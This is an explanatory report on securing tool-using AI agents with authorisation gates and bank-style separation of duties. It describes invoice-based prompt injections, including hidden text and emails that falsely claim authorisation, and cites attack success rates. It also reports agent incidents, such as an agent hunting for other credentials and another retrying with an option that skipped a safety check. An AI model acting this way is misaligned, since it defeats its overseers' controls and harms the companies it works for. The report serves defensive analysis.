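# Authorisation controls as a substitute for refusal in tool-using AI agents

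## What does it mean to control an agent by authorisation rather than refusal?

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, it can send a payment, run a command or delete a file. Companies now connect agents to inboxes, customer records and bank accounts, and much of what an agent reads there comes from strangers. Strangers can sometimes use that text to cause the agent to take an action the company never wanted.

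Developers can train a model to decline harmful requests and ignore instructions planted in what it reads, which is called refusal training. Or they can assume that some attempts to persuade the model will succeed, and put an authorisation control outside it. This control is a rule that determines whether a proposed action may run, regardless of what anyone has persuaded the model of. Banks similarly limit how much they can lose if a clerk makes a mistake, steals or is conned, without first working out which one happened.

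### From the model to the bank account

Suppose a company has an accounts-payable agent that handles payments to suppliers. It reads emailed invoices, can add new payees to the company's banking system, and prepares payments from an account holding $2,000,000. In the simplest version, nobody checks its work, and the bank makes every payment the agent prepares.

The model never operates the company's bank account directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model emits a structured request, and ordinary code runs the operation and returns the result. When an invoice for $14,200 comes in, for example, the company's application sends the text to the model along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to use, in this case to prepare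 a payment of $14,200 to the supplier. The application passes that instruction to the bank and returns the bank's answer to the model, which either reports that it has finished or makes another call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and gives issuing refunds as one example of what a tool might do.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use "tool call" to cover any request by which a model causes an outside system to read, write, transmit or act on information. They say that both low-risk reads and high-consequence writes need authorisation. One threat they list is an agent that has both permission to read data and a tool that can send it out.

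A tool call is structured text until the application executes it. Code can therefore inspect, hold or discard the call before it has any effect, such as transferring money.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a kind of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model.

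David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction. A language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, and an invoice the agent reads sits in the same stream as the company's orders. Training can teach a model to give priority to its real instructions, but the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data.

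Attackers have already tried this with invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and impersonated the target company's founders or chief executives. They carried fake invoices for around $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These are ordinary ways to defraud people, but the emails also contained an instruction for software, written in white text one pixel high using characters that do not display.

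A prompt injection does not need hidden text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 attack email that reads like a note from a busy colleague and that worked half the time in a test with one particular user request. The email includes a statement that the assistant has "full authorization" to fetch employee profiles and submit them to an outside address. A model has to judge whether that statement is true. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) has a principle that covers this case: text an agent reads may inform a decision without granting any authority. For example, an invoice can supply the amount due but not permission to pay it.

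Security engineers call a program that uses its permissions for the wrong party a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators let the compiler write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its use, but that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

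Nobody broke in, and every check passed. The compiler held authority from both the user and the operators, and it could not mark which one it was acting on. An accounts-payable agent that adds a fraudster's bank account as a payee is in the same position, because it does have permission to add payees. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

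The confused deputy problem is worse with agents in one respect. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), in traditional cases it is unclear which party the deputy serves, while with an agent it is unclear what that party meant. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate key to each file, so that naming a file and having permission to write to it became the same thing. David C thinks that no equivalent exists inside a language model, calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", and concludes that designers should focus on limiting what a confused model can do. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released joint guidance on agents, which TechInformed reports includes a confused-deputy scenario.

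### Two places to stop a payment

Refusal happens inside the model. It works only if the model detects that a payment is wrong, using the same text the attacker wrote to make it look right.

Authorisation controls act on the tool call. A policy gate is a program between the agent and its tools that allows an action, denies it or sends it to someone for approval. Agents tend to merge two decisions, which *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes as selecting an action and determining whether that action is authorised. The design separates them and leaves only the first to the model.

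A company may think it has such a gate when it only controls which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes this from controlling what the agent does with those tools. For example, an agent might have a tool that updates the account that receives a merchant's payouts. An injected message could then change the account number in the call from the merchant's to the attacker's. The call would pass a check that the agent is allowed to use the tool and that the number is in the right format. Only a comparison with a list of verified accounts would catch the swap. Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three control the list of tools by default and none checks the actual values against a policy before the call runs.

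The list of verified accounts has to come from somewhere the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, the message that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list, and a rule to pay only known payees would not stop the payment. This matters for the accounts-payable agent because adding payees is part of its job.

In *AGATE* (2026), an operator issues a grant that names the permitted tools and can also set a target, an expiry date, a maximum amount per call, a maximum total and a number of uses. When no grant covers a call, the gate returns "approval required". The approval then applies only to that exact request, including its values, so a manager's approval of a $14,200 payment to one supplier cannot be used for any other payment.

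Such a gate's decision does not depend on the email, the hidden text or the model's reasons, so it is hard to manipulate with persuasive text. But this also means the gate cannot distinguish a forged invoice in a known supplier's name, for a normal amount, from a real one.

### The clerk comparison

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Customers will lie to the worker and sometimes make threats, and the employer expects some of these attempts to succeed, so a separate system caps the refunds that any one customer can receive. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human would face in the same job and to build those.

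Three controls are standard for people who handle payments. Dual approval, which banks also call maker-checker, requires one party to prepare an action and another to approve it. Limits cap the size of a single action or, if cumulative, the total over a period. Segregation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no person or agent can complete it alone.

The accounts-payable agent in its simplest form has none of these. It reads the invoice, creates the payee and prepares the payment, jobs that a careful finance department gives to different people. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that a company that gives one agent access to email, procurement and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Twenty-two invoices of $88,000 come to $1,936,000, nearly the whole account. A cap of $100,000 per payment would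 let all of them through, while a cumulative limit of $250,000 a week would stop the third.

A bank's controls presumably work partly because clerks know they can be dismissed or prosecuted. An agent can't be deterred this way, so the comparison holds only for controls that block or check actions.

### Four sources of harm

An agent can do damage without any attacker, though planted instructions get most of the attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which concerns a coding agent, lists overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. Anthropic reported not seeing the misaligned model in practice at the time. The list omits dishonest users, whom Surapani and colleagues include, as any finance department would. For a company paying invoices, it makes sense to sort the harms into planted instructions, a malicious user,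 honest error, and an agent pursuing its task by unwanted means. A model with its own goals fits best in the last category, since it has also chosen a course nobody asked for.

A malicious user gives the agent harmful instructions through the same channel as legitimate ones. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it returns the salaries. In accounts payable, someone in purchasing might ask the agent to add a relative's company as a payee. Training a model to distrust instructions found in documents does not help here, because the instruction comes from the user. The model might still refuse a request that looked suspicious, but "please add this supplier" looks routine. A gate can catch the request by checking the employee's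 permissions rather than the agent's.

Refusal can do almost nothing to prevent honest mistakes, because refusal training prepares a model to decline requests it recognises as harmful, and in these cases the request itself is harmless. One user told Anthropic's agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An accounts-payable agent could likewise pay the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, or pay the same invoice twice.

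An agent can also go too far in trying to finish its task. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent hit a login error and began searching through configuration files for other credentials. In a third, a safety check blocked a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Similarly, an accounts payable agent might split a $150,000 invoice into two payments to get around a $100,000 cap on single payments. This would bypass the control even if the invoice were genuine.

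A gate treats all four the same way because it checks only the proposed call. Mellafe Zuvic extends the point to a model that someone secretly sabotaged before the company installed it. If the sabotaged model proposes a payment to an unlisted account, the gate denies it just as it would deny an injected one.

### Three versions of the claim

People who favour authorisation over refusal do not all mean the same thing by it.

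The strongest version of the idea is that authorisation replaces refusal entirely. Wei and Xiong (2026) come close to it in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, writing that "authorization, not model alignment, is the control plane for agentic AI". They reason that agents may always fall for some injections, so the defence has to work even when the model is fooled. They propose a design but have not yet measured it in operation. Suresh and Gao, who have built and tested a gate, also argue for authorising actions independently of the model's reasoning, but concede that this cannot make up for a policy that is too permissive or treats the wrong source as trusted. Authorisation could not fully replace refusal if some serious harm regularly came from actions that sensible rules allow but a well-trained model would have refused.

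A more modest claim is that authorisation replaces refusal for some actions. Payments are the natural candidate because a rule can check the amount and recipient. Mellafe Zuvic claims no more than this, since the gate governs tool calls but not the text that the agent returns to a user. To make this claim useful, one would have to specify which actions qualify and show that the rules for them do not block so much ordinary work that staff switch them off.

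The weakest version is that authorisation only supplements refusal. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT supports this: it reports that most known attacks try to make the assistant send private information to an outsider, and that these usually fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. When they don't, a separate mechanism detects the outgoing information and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise pairs continuing work against prompt injection with fixed limits on what agents can reach. If this version is right, putting a model that is easier to trick behind the same controls should increase losses. If losses stay the same, refusal was not contributing much.

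## How reliably does a trained model refuse when it is manipulated?

Trained models refuse most manipulation attempts in tests, but the failure rate varies widely between models and between tests. In a July 2026 evaluation, fewer than one in a thousand planted instructions worked on Anthropic's latest models, even with nothing checking their actions. Nearly one in five worked on an OpenAI model. The lower rate may be good enough for a company that strangers rarely attack, but probably not for one that gets a thousand attempts a year.

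### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. At that stage it will continue a fraudulent email as readily as a recipe. Developers then train it on example conversations. Some pair a harmful request with a refusal, while others pair a request that only sounds harmful, such as a question about how invoice fraud works, with a useful answer. Later the model writes its own replies, people or another model score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained model refuses many harmful requests that were not in its training examples.

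The harmless examples matter because a model could get a perfect score on the harmful ones by refusing everything. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Developers can sometimes improve how a model handles both kinds of request. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones.

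Developers also train models to rank instructions by where they come from. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to do this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text returned by a tool comes last. The team wrote training examples in which these conflict. If a web page in an example contained an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the correct answer was the one the model would have given without that instruction. In other examples, the lower-ranked instruction was consistent with the higher-ranked one, and the model learned to follow it. The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that were not in the examples.

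OpenAI has since automated part of this work. It built a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, and trains its other models against the attacks GPT-Red generates.

### Why the second task is harder for agents

A model can recognise a request to plan a violent attack from the words alone, but for some other requests it has to judge who is asking. "Add this supplier and pay the attached invoice" is a normal thing to ask an accounts-payable agent. The agent should do it if the finance manager typed it, but should refuse, or at least ask, if it came in an email from a stranger.

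The agent also cannot ignore everything it reads in documents. If the manager writes "deal with this morning's invoices", the agent must get every amount, due date and account number from the invoices, along with some legitimate instructions, such as to quote a reference number with the payment. Even "We have changed banks, please use the account below" is sometimes true. The manager hasn't specified how much of this the request covers, so the model has to decide.

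Anthropic encountered a version of this problem with a second model it built to review its coding agent's actions. In most cases where the reviewer let a dangerous action through, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so it made these mistakes without seeing any text from an attacker.

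OpenAI's tests separate direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instruction arrives through a tool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol took the harmful action in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, or about 75 times as often. Two related models, Terra and Luna, did so in 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. Some of the gap may come from the indirect attacks being better written, but it is consistent with models being much worse at judging where an instruction came from when it is embedded in the material they are working on.

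Models still resisted direct attacks better than indirect ones in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, which matter most to an agent reading invoices, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time.

### The July 2026 evaluation

Companies mostly test their own models on their own attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Trajectory Labs, a third party, tested models from two companies on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

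Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. In each scenario, an agent came across a planted instruction while doing a task. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. The agents ran in two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17.

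Each product has a mode in which the agent acts without anyone approving its actions. In that mode, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 an average of 0.09% of the time, which would correspond to two successes in 2,160 runs. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 19.03% of the time, or in 137 of 720 runs.

Trajectory Labs then repeated the test with automated review switched on. Anthropic's version, auto mode, scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and has a separate model check risky actions before they run. None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded. With Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.83% (42 of 720).

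Review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large effect, but the Claude models did far better even without review. The test cannot show whether auto mode's review helped Claude, because only two attacks succeeded, both in unreviewed runs. If review made no difference, both would fall in the unreviewed runs by chance a quarter of the time.

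Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, though it disclosed several limits of the test. The test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so it left out the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions. This could matter a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which might have changed the results.

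A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results. This applied equally to both companies' models, but it means that 0.09% is the success rate of attacks designed to beat a different model. Anyone with a subscription can optimise attacks against the model they are targeting, and those attacks should succeed more often.

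### How much the score depends on the test

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In a public competition that Zou and colleagues (2025) ran against 22 leading agents, more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, about 3.3%. Those models are well out of date, but a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks still tells a company little about an attacker who keeps adapting.

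The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, vary widely between tests. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's own tests, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent using a computer through its screen, and 0% of the time in a coding environment. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the model at 10.7% on LivePI, a separate benchmark. This was the best result among five models, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29.6%.

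Opus 4.6 also resisted manipulation in a public challenge. Simon Willison (2026) described how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to get it to leak a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and had a short list of rules against revealing credentials or running commands because of an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret.

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. The challenge had one secret, one way in and a prompt written for this attack. An agent that works through a screen sees whatever a web page shows it, and can go wrong in many more ways. An accounts-payable agent falls in between. It reads email, as Irarrázaval's assistant did, but its job requires it to act on what the emails contain, so a rule against acting on emails would stop it from paying invoices.

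Newer models have done better. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 in a coding test with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, got the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did badly in July. Both companies released newer models in November 2026, so these results are slightly out of date.

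### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker doesn't have to succeed on the first try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 0.09% per attempt, 1,000 attempts give 1 − 0.9991¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. The table applies the formula to three of the rates above.

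| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Claude models, July test) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's test) | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 19.03% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July test) | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A fraudster could also spread the attempts across companies. Sending one fake invoice to each of 1,000 companies whose agents fail 0.09% of the time would give the same 59% chance that at least one pays, and on average 0.9 of them would. If each invoice were for $88,000, like those in the October campaign against financial controllers, the fraudster would collect about $79,000 on average from a thousand emails. Each company's risk would be less than one in a thousand, so it might reasonably think its agent was safe.

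Real attempts are not independent, however. In the screen-based tests of Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% by the eighth try, but the measured rate was 78.6% by the 200th. Presumably the model gave in quickly in some scenarios and kept resisting in others. Sending the same failed email a thousand more times may achieve very little, while an attacker who learns from each failure can raise the odds. The formula accounts for neither effect, so the true chance could be higher or lower than 59%.

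The 0.09% rate is also uncertain, because it seems to rest on only two successes in 2,160 runs. Even if all the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.33%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be roughly 11% at the low end of that range and 96% at the high end.

A score of zero has the same problem. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, a rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 720 trials this is 0.42%, more than four times the rate for the Claude models without review. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

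The 720 runs also came from only 72 scenarios. If a model that resists an attack once nearly always resists it again, the nine repeats add little, and the evidence is closer to 72 trials than to 720. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 4%. Running three models through the same scenarios doesn't fix this, because it doesn't test any new scenarios. Zero failures in 720 runs is still good evidence that these particular attacks rarely or never work on these models with review switched on. It rules out a failure rate like the 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol, at least for attacks of the same kind. It doesn't prove that the rate is zero, and it is weak evidence about how the models would handle new kinds of attack.

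### The case for relying on refusal

Refusal has improved quickly, which is one reason for companies not to give up on it. Fable 5's failure rate in the adaptive coding test was a fifth of Opus 4.8's. Attacks that Trajectory Labs had optimised against Opus 4.7 barely worked on the next models. Willison, who has long been sceptical of claims that developers have solved prompt injection, wrote in June that the labs' training does appear to make these attacks much harder. If failure rates keep falling by a factor of five with each new model, the problem that companies are building elaborate controls to solve today might soon be small.

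The arithmetic can also overstate the risk to ordinary companies. If each serious attempt has a 0.09% chance of success, a company that receives 20 a year has a 1.8% annual chance that at least one succeeds. Human staff may well be easier to fool. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts also gives the company many chances to notice. In Irarrázaval's challenge, the volume of emails led Google to suspend an account.

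Refusal also works without a policy for each tool. When a company connects its agent to a new payroll system, the model's training applies to that system from the first day. With a policy gate, someone must decide which payroll actions to allow, for whom and up to what amount, and update those rules as the business changes. This is manageable for payments, but much harder for a tool that runs any command the agent types, because there are endless ways to write a harmful command.

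A model's biggest advantage over a gate is probably that it can read context. When a gate can't tell a forged invoice from a real one, a well-trained model might notice that the email address is slightly misspelled, that the purchase order closed in March, and that the supplier has never asked for payment within the hour. A model can also refuse to write something harmful in a reply to a user, whereas a gate doesn't check replies.

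These arguments are strong for a model that a company has tested in its own setting, but weaker for the next model, because refusal can get worse between versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI had to adjust both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering.

Outside testers found a similar problem with *screening evasion*, which means getting round the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model, with its external filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help with this, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout,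 so the lapse in training would not have reached users in this test.

OpenAI fixed that lapse before release because someone had tested for it. A company that buys access to a model usually can't see how the model's training has changed, and it may switch suppliers over price or speed without treating the switch as a security decision. On the July figures, moving an agent whose actions nobody reviews from Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised the attack success rate from around 0.1% to 19%.

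## How do banks contain error and fraud by their own staff, and how well does it work?

Banks split the work of making a payment among several people, cap the amount each person can approve, and afterwards check their records against another party's. Organisations with anti-fraud controls tend to suffer smaller frauds, although it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the controls. Some very large losses have happened at banks whose staff followed the procedures.

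A bank has to assume that some of its staff will steal and that many more will make mistakes, however carefully it hires. A company using an AI agent has the same problem, even if it chooses a model with good test results. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. In 64% of cases, the organisation had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. These figures leave out anyone who failed a check and wasn't hired, so they don't show that the checks are useless.

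### Books that balance and books that are true

David Clark and David Wilson explained the logic of these controls in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. Businesses had used two mechanisms against both since long before computers.

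One control is the well-formed transaction, in which staff may change the accounts only through set procedures that keep them consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping is an example. When a company pays a supplier $14,200, the bookkeeper records $14,200 less in cash and $14,200 less owed to suppliers. If a clerk lowered only the cash figure, the books would no longer balance, and anyone who added them up would notice. On a computer, staff can't edit the figures directly and have to use programs that make both entries.

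However, books can balance and still be false, because a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist also produces two matching entries. The accounting system can't check the records against what is in the warehouse, so Clark and Wilson add separation of duty, their name for segregation of duties. If the people who handle the different parts of a transaction are independent of each other, their records should agree only when they describe something that happened.

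Clark and Wilson illustrate this with a purchase. One employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and a third records the invoice. A fourth authorises payment only after the other three steps have been done properly. If one person did all four jobs, they could order goods from a fictitious company, record a delivery that never came, enter an invoice and pay it. The books would balance, and the only sign of the fraud would be that the shelves held less than the records showed. With four people, an employee who invents a supplier also needs the one who records arrivals to lie.

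The accounts-payable agent handles the invoice step and much of the payment step. The company can still catch a false invoice if someone compares it with order and delivery records made by other people.

Clark and Wilson also separate writing the programs from running them. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment program that diverts a little money on each run, and then run it.

### Rules that depend on who did the earlier steps

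The simplest way to divide work is by job title, so that clerks only enter invoices and supervisors only approve payments. Nash and Poland point out in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that office staff don't keep strictly to such roles. When invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help the clerks enter them, which is harmless as long as the officer doesn't then verify the same invoices.

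Under Nash and Poland's rule, a person may carry out a step on an invoice only if they have permission for that type of step and have done no other step on that invoice. To enforce this, the computer keeps a list with each invoice of who has done which step, and checks it before allowing the next one.

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes a similar case with cheques. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. If Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it, the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque but lets Harry do so. Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

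The rule can also connect different records. In Sandhu's example, if Dick opened an account, he can't approve cheques for it. Permissions based on job title would not prevent this, because supervisors both open accounts and approve cheques. Similarly, whoever adds a supplier as a payee should not approve payments to it, so that one person can't both invent a supplier and pay it.

A company can separate duties too strictly. Nash and Poland give the example of a lunch break when the only authorised person in the office has already done an earlier step. If the rules force everyone to wait, staff will "borrow" a colleague's password, and the records will then show two people when one person did both steps. Their solution is to let another authorised person redo the earlier step and take responsibility for it. Sandhu points out that an account may have hundreds of entries a year. An organisation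 with a few dozen clerks could not operate if every entry required a different person, so the rule should apply to each voucher instead.

### The everyday controls

Maker-checker applies segregation of duties to a single payment. The maker enters the payee and the amount, and the bank doesn't send the payment until the checker has compared them with the invoice or the customer's instruction. The checker should catch a maker who types an extra zero or tries to pay a friend. The control fails if the checker approves without looking or is part of the fraud.

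Nash and Poland describe a strict system from around 1990, in which financial institutions used several thousand hand-held devices called the RGL250 to authorise payment instructions. A clerk typed in the instruction, then an officer from a Green team and an officer from a Yellow team each approved it. The device calculated an eight-digit code only after both approvals, and the receiving bank could use the code to confirm that the instruction was authentic and unaltered. Every morning, two managers activated one or two officers from each team. This made collusion "only safe by chance", in Clark and Wilson's phrase, because a dishonest Green officer couldn't count on an accomplice in Yellow being active that day.

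The clerk didn't have to log in to the device, so anyone could have typed the instructions. Auditors accepted this because each officer was personally accountable for the instructions they approved, including the accuracy of the clerk's typing.

Payment limits reduce the damage when other checks fail. A clerk might be able to send up to $10,000 alone but need a supervisor's signature for anything larger. The limit doesn't separate good payments from bad ones, but it restricts how much one bad payment can cost and lets supervisors focus on the larger ones. Because staff can split a large payment into small ones, banks also use cumulative limits.

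In reconciliation, someone who doesn't make payments compares the company's ledger with the bank's statement after the money has moved. This can expose a payment that a clerk made without recording, which appears only on the statement, or a customer's payment that a clerk recorded but pocketed, which appears only in the ledger. The comparison works because the clerk can't edit the bank's statement. It won't catch a properly recorded payment to a fake supplier, because that appears in both.

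Job rotation and mandatory leave target frauds that need constant attention. For example, a clerk might steal one customer's payment, cover the gap with a second customer's, cover that gap with a third's, and so on. If the clerk has to take two weeks off, whoever fills in will start getting complaints from customers who have already paid. Rotation has the same effect and also makes it harder for two employees to build the trust that a joint fraud needs.

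### What the fraud figures show

ACFE asked each victim's fraud examiner which of 18 controls the organisation had at the time. The table shows the median losses and lists controls with the same figures on one line.

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 |
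| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Formal fraud risk assessments | $80,000 | $150,000 |
| Fraud training for managers | $84,000 | $150,000 |
| Fraud training for employees | $85,000 | $141,000 |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 |
| Internal audit department; hotline; external audit of accounts; external audit of financial reporting controls | $100,000 | $150,000 |
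| Management certification of accounts | $100,000 | $148,000 |
| Anti-fraud policy | $90,000 | $126,000 |
| Independent audit committee; dedicated fraud team | $100,000 | $125,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 |

Losses were lower with each of the 18 controls, but these correlations don't show that the controls reduced losses. Victims with a code of conduct lost half as much as those without one, the same reduction as for surprise audits. A written code seems unlikely to prevent as much loss as an unannounced audit. More likely, organisations that write one are better run in other ways. Size is probably not the main explanation. Small businesses are much less likely to have a code, but the median loss was about the same for the smallest organisations ($126,000) as for the largest ($123,000).

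The sample also isn't random. ACFE asked examiners to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which they were reasonably sure who had done it. The sample therefore omits frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that a control prevented. This could bias the figures in either direction. If surprise audits find small thefts that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, they lower the median loss without necessarily saving any money. If a control prevents most small thefts, the remaining thefts are larger on average, and the control looks less effective than it is.

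The bigger problem for anyone deciding how to control an agent is that the 18 controls don't include segregation of duties, dual approval or payment limits. The study has only indirect evidence on these. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases. In another 19%, they said the main weakness was that the organisation had controls but somebody overrode them.

The figures on collusion are more useful. Median losses were $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 for two people, and $324,000 for three or more. The median fraud lasted 12 months regardless of group size, so larger groups stole faster rather than for longer. This is consistent with the idea that dividing up work limits what one person can steal alone. ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can get around controls together. But the causation may also run the other way,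 since a big fraud may need more people. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases, and their accomplices included suppliers and customers, who are outside any division of work within the organisation.

### Three failures

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion on stock indices, about 400 times his desk's limit of €125 million. The limit applied to the net position, which is what remains after bets on a rise and bets on a fall cancel out. The bank's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), found that Kerviel hid his real trades by entering fictitious ones in the opposite direction. His manager checked the desk's net position against the limit, as he should have, and it appeared to be within it.

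A bank should discover a fictitious trade when it asks the other party to confirm it. Kerviel chose trades with start dates far in the future, which banks confirm only a few days before they begin, and cancelled them before confirmation was due. The investigators found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures, but no procedure required them to look at cancelled trades. FX Markets' *Kerviel acted alone* reports that internal monitors raised alarms 93 times and that staff accepted his explanations too readily. The accounting firm PwC (2008), which reviewed the controls for the bank's board, found that staff had confused clearing a discrepancy with checking that the explanation for it was true.

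Closing the position lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the profits Kerviel had hidden in 2007. The limit failed because the bank calculated it from records that he could change. He had also worked in the back office, and Next Finance's *French bank Societe Generale* says that he knew the control procedures in detail from that job. A compulsory holiday might have exposed him, since he had to keep replacing his fictitious trades. Four times, a senior manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave, but didn't make him take it.

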